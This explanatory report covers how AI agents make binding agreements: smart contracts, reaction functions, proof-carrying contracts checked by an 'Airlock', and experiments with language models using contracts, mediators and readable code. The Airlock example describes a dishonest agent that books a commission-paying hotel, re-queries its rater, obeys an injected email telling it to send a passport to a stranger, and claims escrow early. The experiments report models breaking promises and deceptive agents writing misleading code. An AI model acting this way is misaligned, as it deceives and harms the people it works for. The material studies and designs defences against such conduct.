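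A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 0.5 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Mutual cooperation still gives the highest total, −2. If the players have promised each other payments that make both cooperate, at least one player, say Player 1, ends up with −1 or less, because payments only move value between the players.

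Player 1 can do better by replacing its promises with two others, while Player 2's promises stay as they are:

1. If both cooperate, Player 1 pays Player 2 an enormous sum.
2. If Player 1 defects and Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 returns anything Player 2 has promised to pay in that case and adds 1.1.

Player 2 now prefers to cooperate whatever Player 1 does. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 receives the enormous sum. If Player 1 defects, Player 2 gets −3 + 1.1 = −1.9 by cooperating and at most −2 by defecting. The only purpose of the first promise is to make Player 1 unwilling to cooperate, because cooperating would mean paying the enormous sum. Player 1 therefore defects and gets 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6, which is better than −1.

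No set of separate promises can therefore sustain mutual cooperation in this game, because one player would always gain by changing theirs. With the original payoffs, Player 1 would not gain from the manoeuvre, since they would get 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. The results differ because greed is now 1.5, while fear is still 1.

A joint contract avoids the problem if it takes effect only when both players accept it and it rules out further side payments. Neither player can then rewrite its own part. With a penalty above 1.5, both cooperate and each gets −1, rather than the −2 each gets if either refuses to sign. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen modelled negotiations over contracts like this. With two players, all the equilibria they consider consistent are efficient. With more than two players who may choose whether to take part, some situations have only inefficient consistent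 equilibria.

Contracts can also achieve only what the parties will accept. In the threat game, the Threatener gets a payoff of 5 if it makes its threat and the Target gives in. If the Threatener expects the Target to give in, it has no reason to sign a contract that penalises threats unless somebody compensates it.

### Committing to a reaction

Gudmundsson and Hougaard study a different use of smart contracts, in which each player commits to a reaction function. This rule specifies the player's action for each combination of the other players' actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are only four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, do the same as the other player, or do the opposite. Reaction functions are much simpler to analyse and implement than programs that read one another's code, because those programs can follow infinitely many rules.

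An outcome can occur only if it fits every player's rule. If each of two players commits to doing whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the outcome they like best among those that fit, so both expect mutual cooperation, which gives each of them −1. A player who switches to always defecting leaves mutual defection as the only outcome that fits, and gets −2. This pair of rules is therefore an equilibrium, and no other pair supports mutual cooperation.

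For two players, their main result resembles the folk theorems for program games. An outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least their maxmin payoff, the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the other player does. In the threat game, the Target's maxmin payoff is −5 and the Threatener's is 0. Both the outcome without a threat and the one in which the Target gives in meet this condition.

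With four or more players, every outcome can be an equilibrium, including terrible ones. Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider this too flexible, so they look for "safe" rules. A safe rule gives its owner at least the maxmin payoff, the most a player can guarantee, whatever actions the others take. Matching the other player is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it yields −2 at worst, which is the maxmin payoff. It is unsafe in Chicken, because a driver who matches a reckless opponent gets −10, whereas swerving guarantees −1.

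The approach suits joint investments, where the action is a transfer of deposited money. Each player submits a rule and a deposit. A coordinating contract then finds an outcome that fits all the rules, makes the investments and returns what is left. Suppose three players can contribute to a project that benefits everyone, and two of them commit to giving the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. If the third never contributes and the other two each give x, then x must equal x/2 rounded down, which is possible only if x is zero. The third player therefore can't benefit from the others' contributions without contributing, and does better by contributing if the project is worth enough to all three.

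These mathematical results hold for players who know all the payoffs. The players are also assumed to be optimistic about which outcome will occur and to prefer any outcome to having rules that no outcome satisfies. If one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both rules, and somebody has to decide what happens.

### Who runs the device?

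Researchers studying cooperation between AI agents often assume a trusted mediator who collects the agents' commitments and carries them out. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) object that the mediator may have its own interests. For example, it could take a bribe to misreport one agent's commitment, and no single agent could prove it. They propose using cryptography and networks such as blockchains, which spread the mediator's job over many computers. They also recommend these networks as a testing ground, because programs on them already compete for real money.

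Much of their paper describes what goes wrong on blockchains. The operators who add transactions to a blockchain see them first and choose their order. An operator can simulate a pending trade, then insert its own trade just before or after it and profit at the other party's expense. Blockchain researchers call this maximal extractable value. An AI system that sent a commitment through such a network would reveal its strategy to the operator in advance.

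Agents can also attack the process. Sun and colleagues expect some to flood the network so that the mediator never receives their rivals' commitments, or to submit false information about themselves. Others may learn to propose contracts that give the proposer nearly all the gains from cooperating. They mention one incident in which somebody exploited a flaw in a commitment's payoffs, causing a $20 million loss. All six researchers worked for organisations in the blockchain industry, so their confidence in the technology's future is unsurprising, but they base their list of weaknesses on experience with it.

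### A proof before every action

Smart contracts control assets on a blockchain, but an AI agent may also send documents, book hotels or share secrets. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose binding such an agent by requiring it to attach to every action a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

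The contract contains a goal and clauses that must hold at every instant. It can also include an escrow, money the Airlock holds until the agent proves it has reached the goal. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools. Both parties can confirm through remote attestation that the Airlock is running the software they agreed on, so it matters little who owns the machine.

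The main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency, whose AI agent is to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. The terms are:

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Budget clause | Commitments of at most 2000 EUR, including fees |
| Hotel clause | Only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Passport clause | The passport goes only to the designated consulate |
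| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Escrow | 300 EUR, separate from the budget, for the agency on completion |
| End without completion | Refund of the escrow after 30 days or if the consulate refuses the visa |

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an "expert", here a particular AI model with a particular prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. They agree in advance to treat its recorded rating as the answer.

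Ciliberto and colleagues describe what happens when the agent is dishonest. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking satisfies the hotel clause, and the Airlock rejects it. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the recorded 5, because the hotel and evidence have not changed. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books one night for 900 EUR.

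Later, the agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address. It tries to follow them, but the address doesn't belong to the consulate, so no valid proof exists. It also tries to claim the 300 EUR before the visa has arrived, and the Airlock rejects that too. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the goal has been met. The Airlock then pays the agency without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the money after the agency has done the work.

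### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. It uses a model of each tool, which lists every state of affairs that could occur while the tool runs. Let D(s, s′) mean that the tool, starting in state s, might lead to state s′, and let C(s′) mean that s′ satisfies all the clauses. For every starting state s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove two things:

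1. There is at least one state s′ with D(s, s′).
2. Every state s′ with D(s, s′) also satisfies C(s′).

The first condition ensures that the model covers the action. Without it, an action missing from the model would pass the second condition automatically, because it would have no listed outcomes to check. The second condition covers intermediate states as well as the final one, so an agent can't overspend briefly and then correct the balance.

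Suppose the agent has committed 900 EUR and wants to book the other two nights for at most 1,200 EUR. In the model, the agent might pay the full 1,200, which would bring the total to 2,100 and make the second condition false, so the agent cannot prove it. With a maximum of 1,100 EUR, the highest possible total is exactly 2,000 and the proof is simple arithmetic. The contract doesn't need a limit for each night, and the agent can divide the budget as it likes.

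The world may change while the agent is working on a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock runs regular control steps, in which it reads the current state and can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request specifies how many of these steps may pass before the action, and the proof must hold for every state those steps could lead to. If the proof takes too long, the request expires and the agent has to try again.

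The Airlock only has to check the agent's proof about one action at a time, whereas DupocBot, in the program games, has to find a proof about what another program will do. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the Airlock doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour. The agent can use any method to find the proof, including a separate AI system that specialises in mathematics.

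### What is proved and what is assumed

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests. If the contract pays out, the agent had reached the goal when the payment began. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins either the payment or the termination procedure by then. These guarantees hold even if the agent tries to cheat. The researchers have checked their definitions and proofs in Lean, the language Duclaux and colleagues used for their programs.

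The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent book an unrated hotel |
| The models cover everything the tools can do | The booking tool sometimes reserves two rooms, but its model allows for only one |
| The control steps start the contract properly and keep to its clauses | The Airlock begins the refund after the deadline |
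| The Airlock runs as specified | Somebody changes the passport's destination after the check |
| The records match the world | The records show 900 EUR, but the hotel has charged 950 |
| The clauses capture what the parties want | The hotel has a rating of 8 but is in the wrong city |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the password to the family's bank account |

Much of the difficulty therefore moves from the agent to its surroundings. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest building contracts from reusable modules, such as one for payments, that come with models and proofs. The parties would also record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. A payment company, for example, might accept responsibility for never charging more than the instructed amount.

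The theorems don't guarantee that the work will get done. An agent that finds no proofs can do nothing, and a hotel's website may never respond. The travel contract is an illustration, and nobody has yet measured how often agents would find the proofs they need or what resources this would take. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves the case of several agents sharing resources to a sequel.

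The last assumption is hardest to meet for a system with many ways to act, such as one that runs a country's defences. The Airlock could hold it to a promise of peace only if every weapon it controlled were behind the Airlock.

### Missing terms and missing facts

Even perfect enforcement can't fix a badly written contract. Szabo observed that most contract disputes involve something the parties didn't foresee or specify. A court can ask what they would have wanted, but a program applies the terms as written. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates and destinations must match. An agent could satisfy every clause of that contract by booking a flight to one city and a hotel in another.

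Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in 2019. Ciliberto and colleagues cite them for the point that no contract specifies everything its parties care about. A capable agent makes these gaps more dangerous because, if it has a reason to save money or effort, it will look for the cheapest or easiest way to satisfy the wording, and the result may be far from what the other party meant.

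Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI agents could help to draft contracts and search for outcomes that comply with the terms but that nobody wants. The parties could then revise the terms to rule out those outcomes before signing. This would help with situations that a person or program can imagine in advance. It would also require the parties to trust the agent that drafts the contract, which may favour one side.

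A contract may also depend on facts that a program can't observe. The program can confirm that money has moved between two accounts, but for most events outside the computer it has to rely on a sensor, a person or another company's records. In the travel contract, for example, a hotel could write its description to impress the AI model that serves as the expert, and the Airlock would correctly record the inflated rating. An arms agreement would face the same problem on a larger scale, since a deposit doesn't deter a violation that nobody can detect.

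Automatic enforcement also makes mistakes harder to undo. A court can excuse a party who made an honest error or faced an emergency, but a program makes only the exceptions written into it. The parties could allow an administrator to change the contract, but then they would have to trust the administrator. Even an administrator could not reverse some actions, such as the agent sending the passport to the wrong person, because a refund would not make its contents secret again.

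Ciliberto and colleagues mention insurance and automatic refunds as ways to deal with such failures. For example, a contract could compare its payment instructions with the bank's statements and refund any difference from a reserve. But an automatic remedy can fail in the same ways as any other tool, and it can only respond to failures that appear in the records.

### Contracts without a court

Legal systems have begun to address agreements that machines make or carry out. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2025 text by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, on who is responsible. The law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person that can be liable for breaking a contract, although the people or companies behind it may be. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that even if the law did, a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care about a breach,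 so they want to prevent breaches instead of relying on compensation.

A program will also enforce agreements that the law would not. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are rival shops that cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. The contract with a penalty of 1.5 then enforces a cartel. A court would normally refuse to uphold the contract and might fine both shops, but the program collects the penalty from any shop that lowers its prices. This harms the customers, whom the contract's terms don't mention.

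Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that certain contracts could require approval or disclosure before anyone may use an Airlock to enforce them. Somebody would then have to decide which agreements to allow, and each Airlock's host would have to apply that decision. On a blockchain open to everyone, a cartel could deploy its contract without anyone's permission.

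## Experiments in which AI agents make binding agreements

The theory of contracts mostly describes players who know all the payoffs and never misread the terms. Language models misread terms fairly often, so researchers have begun to test whether the models can use contracts, mediators and readable code to cooperate.

Earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let such programs sign formal contracts and reported that this helped in social dilemmas (games like the Prisoner's Dilemma). *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) points out that the programs bargained only over a parameter of a fixed contract. A related project applied the approach to the video game Minecraft, but its contracts could still only alter rewards.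 *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) adds that some contracts of this kind rule out wasteful equilibria but may divide the gains very unequally.

Language models can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and write the terms of their own agreements, so the newer experiments let the agents decide more.

### Four ways to sustain cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. All these models date from 2024 or 2025. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, so that a model could not simply recall a famous game by name. (In one response that the researchers print, Gemini recognises "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs anyway.)

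The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
- **Public Goods Game.** Each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point. Everyone ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
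- **Traveller's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Naming 4 against a seller who names 5 therefore yields 6, and the same reasoning drives both prices down to 2.
- **Trust Game.** Player 1 decides whether to invest, and Player 2 decides whether to share the returns without seeing what Player 1 chose. Each gets 10 if Player 1 invests and Player 2 shares, but Player 2 can keep all 20. If Player 1 does not invest and Player 2 would not have shared, each gets 4.

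With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, each player meets new partners every round and sees their recent record. In a fuller version, each player also sees the records of those partners' earlier partners.

A mediator is a rule for playing on behalf of whoever delegates to it, and its action may depend on how many players delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 2. A player who stays out while the other delegates faces a defector and gets at most 1. Delegating therefore works like a conditional commitment to cooperate, and neither player has to read the other's code.

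A contract sets a payment for each action, which the player who takes that action either receives from the others or pays to them. Each agent designed a mediator or contract, then voted for as many of the proposals as it liked, and the proposal with the most votes won. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it, which prevents the manipulation that one-sided promises allow.

The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all. The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which more successful models become more common.

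| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
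| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected nearly all the time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time, but it too mostly kept its point in the Public Goods Game.

The Trust Game scores are harder to interpret than the others because whenever Player 1 invests, the two players get 20 points in total, whether or not Player 2 shares. The average payoff therefore shows how often Player 1 invested but not how often Player 2 shared. The contract's advantage is clearest in the Public Goods Game, where three players have to cooperate at once.

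### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

The spread in these results is surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can support the same outcomes in equilibrium. If every player prefers some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria, the players can reach that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium with contracts or mediation. They can also do so with repetition or the fuller version of reputation, as long as another round is likely enough. For reputation with shorter records, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that the better outcome can be a Nash equilibrium.

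In each proof, the players aim for the better outcome and fall back on the worse one if anybody deviates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a contract entitles each cooperator to 2 points from the other player. The payments cancel out if both cooperate. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, because the payment exceeds the 1 point gained by defecting. Each player proposes this contract, votes only for it, signs it, and defects if a different contract wins or somebody refuses to sign. Nobody gains by changing their part in this plan.

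With repetition, the players cooperate until somebody defects. Defecting gains a player 1 point at once and costs 1 point in each later round in which the other player punishes it. Even if the punishment lasts only for the three rounds that the players can remember, the expected cost is

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95,

so defecting doesn't pay.

But the theorem only establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the theorem does not explain how six different models would all come to expect the cooperative one. The mechanisms differ greatly in how much a player has to predict about others. A player who has signed the contract above can cooperate without predicting anything about its partner. With repetition, it has to guess how the partner will respond to its actions, and with reputation, how a series of strangers will interpret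 its record.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the considerations in that reasoning. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of cases under the reputation mechanism, far more often than under the other mechanisms. Models under the reputation mechanism also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. A good record therefore did little to win cooperation, and a few defectors could spoil the records of everyone who punished them.

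Fuller records lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the agents saw fewer past rounds. It also tended to work better when future rounds were less likely, even though that should make cooperation harder to sustain.

Simulated selection changed the results, especially for repetition. The simulation started with equal numbers of each model and let the more successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the populations became almost fully cooperative. In the unmodified games, selection removed the relatively cooperative GPT-4o and the average fell to 0.02. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, where results depend on the whole mix of partners. The mechanisms therefore seem to reward the models that use them well. This is encouraging for markets where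 users can replace a poor negotiator, but two powerful systems that meet once over something important would be closer to the unselected mixture.

### How good were the proposals?

AI agents that can sign contracts sometimes write ones that don't work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, delegating to the mediators that agents proposed was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o and one other model in each game often proposed mediators that failed.

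Contracts did better in the simpler games. In the Public Goods Game, 94% of contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, the success rate was 83% for contracts written by Claude and 50% to 67% for the rest. The Trust Game may be harder partly because it requires a larger payment. A contract has to make defection more than 1 point worse relative to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but more than 10 points worse in the Trust Game, where Player 2 gains 10 points by keeping the returns.

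Several bad proposals did little harm if one agent proposed a good one and the others recognised it. At least one proposal won everybody's approval 70% to 90% of the time, except for mediators in the Public Goods Game and contracts in the Trust Game. All the players signed the winning contract even more often. They adopted the winning mediator less often, because GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate to it. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

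Contracts also moved points between players in ways that had little to do with cooperation. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have got if everyone had. Both averages are very uncertain because they come from few games, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Such an agent can sign a binding agreement, keep to it, and lose to a partner that does not cooperate.

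The researchers also tested the mechanisms in the Stag Hunt, an easier problem in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the other cooperates too. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because the payments complicated a game that didn't need them.

### Contracts for a journey

The contracts in these games are one line long, and play follows immediately. Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench, a test in which the agents must work out what help they will need and then rely on each other over several moves.

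Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the neutral start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. If both players take a six-move path, the shortest possible, their scores total 140.

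In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips directly, but they can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. They can also break these promises, so the player who helps first risks getting nothing back.

The researchers used 80 boards. On 20, each player could reach the goal alone, and on another 20, each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only Blue needed help. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. They told each model to be selfish and, in the main experiment, paired it with a copy of itself.

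Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract, depending on the version of the experiment:

- In a coded contract, they agreed on which squares each would pay for. Another language model turned the agreement into structured data, and both players had to accept the result. The game's software then transferred the chips automatically. A player who had promised a chip and no longer had it scored 0.
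- A natural-language contract covered the same kind of promise, but the conversation itself served as the contract. The judge model reread it at each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.
- In a points contract, the players agreed on how many points each would give the other on reaching the goal.

On average, coded contracts raised the joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Natural-language contracts left it at 75% and points contracts at 78%. The average hides large differences between models:

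| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint score without a contract | Joint score with a coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the three models with the lowest scores. The others were already doing well, although Scout broke about half its promises.

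Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which the players swapped chips immediately, so there was no promise to break. In that version, coded contracts raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84. The larger gain in the main version suggests that the contracts helped mainly by making promises reliable, as the theory of commitment predicts.

Games between different models support this. The researchers paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen-3-30B on the boards where each player needed the other. The table gives the first mover's average score, followed by its partner's.

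| First mover and partner | No contract | Coded contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

In games without a contract where Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43. Qwen used GPT-4.1's help to finish and then stopped cooperating. A contract written in code made this impossible, and both players did better. The contract did not help when the partner was reliable. Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and in those games the contract slightly lowered the joint score.

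### Why plain-language contracts did worse

On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a coded one. With a natural-language contract, they both reached it in 46% of games, less often than with no contract.

The judge is an obvious possible cause, because it had to interpret a long and sometimes muddled conversation, but Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 approved moves they checked under these contracts. In each, the judge had confused a square with a nearby one. This check would not reveal moves that the judge wrongly refused. The contracts also covered about as much as the coded ones, roughly 1.3 squares per player.

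Each player needed help with two squares, and either kind of contract usually left a gap that the players had to fill with further promises during the game. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 with natural-language contracts. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% of the time with coded ones. The models seem to have treated a conversation that ended in agreement as if it had settled everything, while the list of squares in a coded contract may have made it easier to notice what was missing.

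This differs from the problem of incomplete contracts that lawyers and economists worry about, where the parties fail to foresee some event. Here all the information was on the board from the start, and the researchers even gave each player both players' best paths.

### Who gained on unequal boards

On the boards where only Blue needed help, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. This improves the joint score but gives a selfish Red little reason to sign.

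Red could have done much better. Suppose Blue lacks a single red chip and both players take six-move paths. If Red doesn't help, it finishes with 70 points and Blue with none. If Red supplies the chip for Blue's move, Red finishes with 65 and Blue with 75. Both players would then be better off than without the help if Blue gave Red more than 5 but fewer than 75 points in return.

GPT-4.1 reached such a deal in one negotiation. It played Red and demanded 20 points for its help. Blue said this was a lot for a single chip and offered 5, and they settled on 18. If both players took the paths above, Red would finish with 83 points and Blue with 57.

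Finding the deal did not guarantee that both players would benefit, because a points contract gives Red a reason to help but leaves the players to arrange the help themselves. In the main version of the game, GPT-4.1 signed a points contract every time, but on unequal boards the two players never both beat the scores they could have reached alone. Across all six models, both players did so in none of the games without a contract, 6% of games with coded contracts and 10% of games with points contracts.

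The type of contract also affected how the players divided the gains. On unequal boards, 49% of coded contracts assigned each player the same number of squares, even though Red had a much stronger position. Points contracts were far more lopsided, and 39% of them gave only one player anything. Red also opened every negotiation, and under points contracts it secured around 60% of the points even on boards where neither player had an advantage.

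Pressure and information both helped Red, the stronger side. On unequal boards, Red's "take it or leave it" offers were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they could not. Red could demand more for its help when it saw that Blue had no alternative. Transparency may therefore make agreements both easier to trust and less equal.

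### Models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested the other main route to binding agreement, the program game. They first examined whether language models can predict what another player's program will do. The models read 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

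OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 88% of the programs correctly when the researchers removed comments and revealing names such as "Tit for Tat", and 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with random characters. The models were therefore largely following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy a lot, from 40% to 80% for one small model. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

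This accuracy is impressive but falls well short of what program equilibrium assumes. A player that misjudges one opponent in eight will sometimes cooperate with a defector. The test was also relatively easy, since the opponent always did the same thing and nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both sides. In each match, the two programs played ten rounds of a game, and each received the other's source code as an input. Between matches, both agents saw the code and the results and wrote new programs. Each series had ten matches, and the researchers ran ten series for each pairing of three kinds of agent. One kind was instructed to maximise its payoff, one to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and one to use deception wherever it helped.

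The experiments used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 whenever the opponent takes one of that colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The agents' instructions affected the strategies they wrote into their programs. GPT-4o judged each program by comparing it with the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they made much use of feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The purely selfish agents mixed attack and defence. One deceptive agent wrote a Coin Game program that simulated a greedy reply to each of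 its possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three kinds of agent did best against cooperative opponents, which shows moderate exploitation. In a simulation where successful types spread, the purely selfish type took over completely in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

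The programs analysed the opponent's source code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents found that variants of tit for tat worked nearly as well as any other strategy and were hard to exploit. The agents still adapted to each other, but between matches, by studying the opponent's last program before writing their own.

This limits what the experiment shows about program equilibrium. Tit for tat sustains cooperation in a repeated game even when programs can't read each other's code, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. A game played only once would isolate that effect, because a program could respond only to its opponent's code and not to earlier moves. Each agent could also replace its program after every match, so it was never bound for more than ten rounds.

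### What the experimenters supplied

In all three experiments, the researchers' software made the agreements binding. Tewolde and colleagues added contract payments to the players' scores, with no deposit and no stated upper limit, so a player could promise more than it would earn in the game. In the board game, the software moved the chips and neither player could bribe the judge. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each program its opponent's real code and then ran that same code, so nobody had to verify that the code shown was the code that would run. The attacks that blockchain researchers describe, such as inspecting a rival's commitment before it takes effect or blocking it, were impossible.

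The agents also worked within formats designed by others. Some filled in a payment for each action, others a list of squares or a number of points. Even the agents that wrote whole programs submitted them to a system the researchers had built. No agent had to find a third party both sides trusted, put up collateral, or work out how to prove it would keep its word. An agent that negotiates well inside such a system might be unable to build one.

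The agents played only for points, and most were instructed to care only about their own. A model playing for points may accept a risky contract that it would refuse if a mistake could ruin the people it represents, or it may bargain harder because losing has no real consequences. The experiments provide no evidence on whether either effect occurs.

The experiments also leave out the more dangerous use of commitment, because every contract needed the consent of both sides and none of the games had a Threatener who could bind itself to punish a refusal. Red's ultimatums came closest, but Red only threatened to walk away. A different experiment would be needed to test how readily language models would bind themselves to do harm if they had the means.

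## Which causes of conflict binding agreements would remove

Even if two powerful parties could sign any agreement and be certain that both would keep it, they might still fight, depending on the cause of their conflict. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever go to war, since war destroys things that both sides want. In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

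Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. It exists as long as fighting is costly, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the stakes are finely divisible. Wanting the prize badly, or expecting to win it, therefore doesn't explain a war between rational parties. Something must keep them from finding a better settlement or from relying on it. Fearon considers three possibilities:

- The parties cannot commit to a settlement, because at least one of them would have reason to break it.
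- They have private information about their strength or their willingness to fight, and reason to misstate it.
- The stakes are indivisible, and no available outcome satisfies both sides.

He sets aside wars that leaders start because they are irrational or because other people suffer the consequences. Better ways of making promises would not obviously prevent those wars.

### When one side is growing stronger

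Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and nearly all of its value lies in the future. War would cost each side 0.1. A would win a war today with probability 0.5 and a war tomorrow with probability 0.8.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| War tomorrow | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The best B can hope for if it waits | 0.7 | 0.3 |
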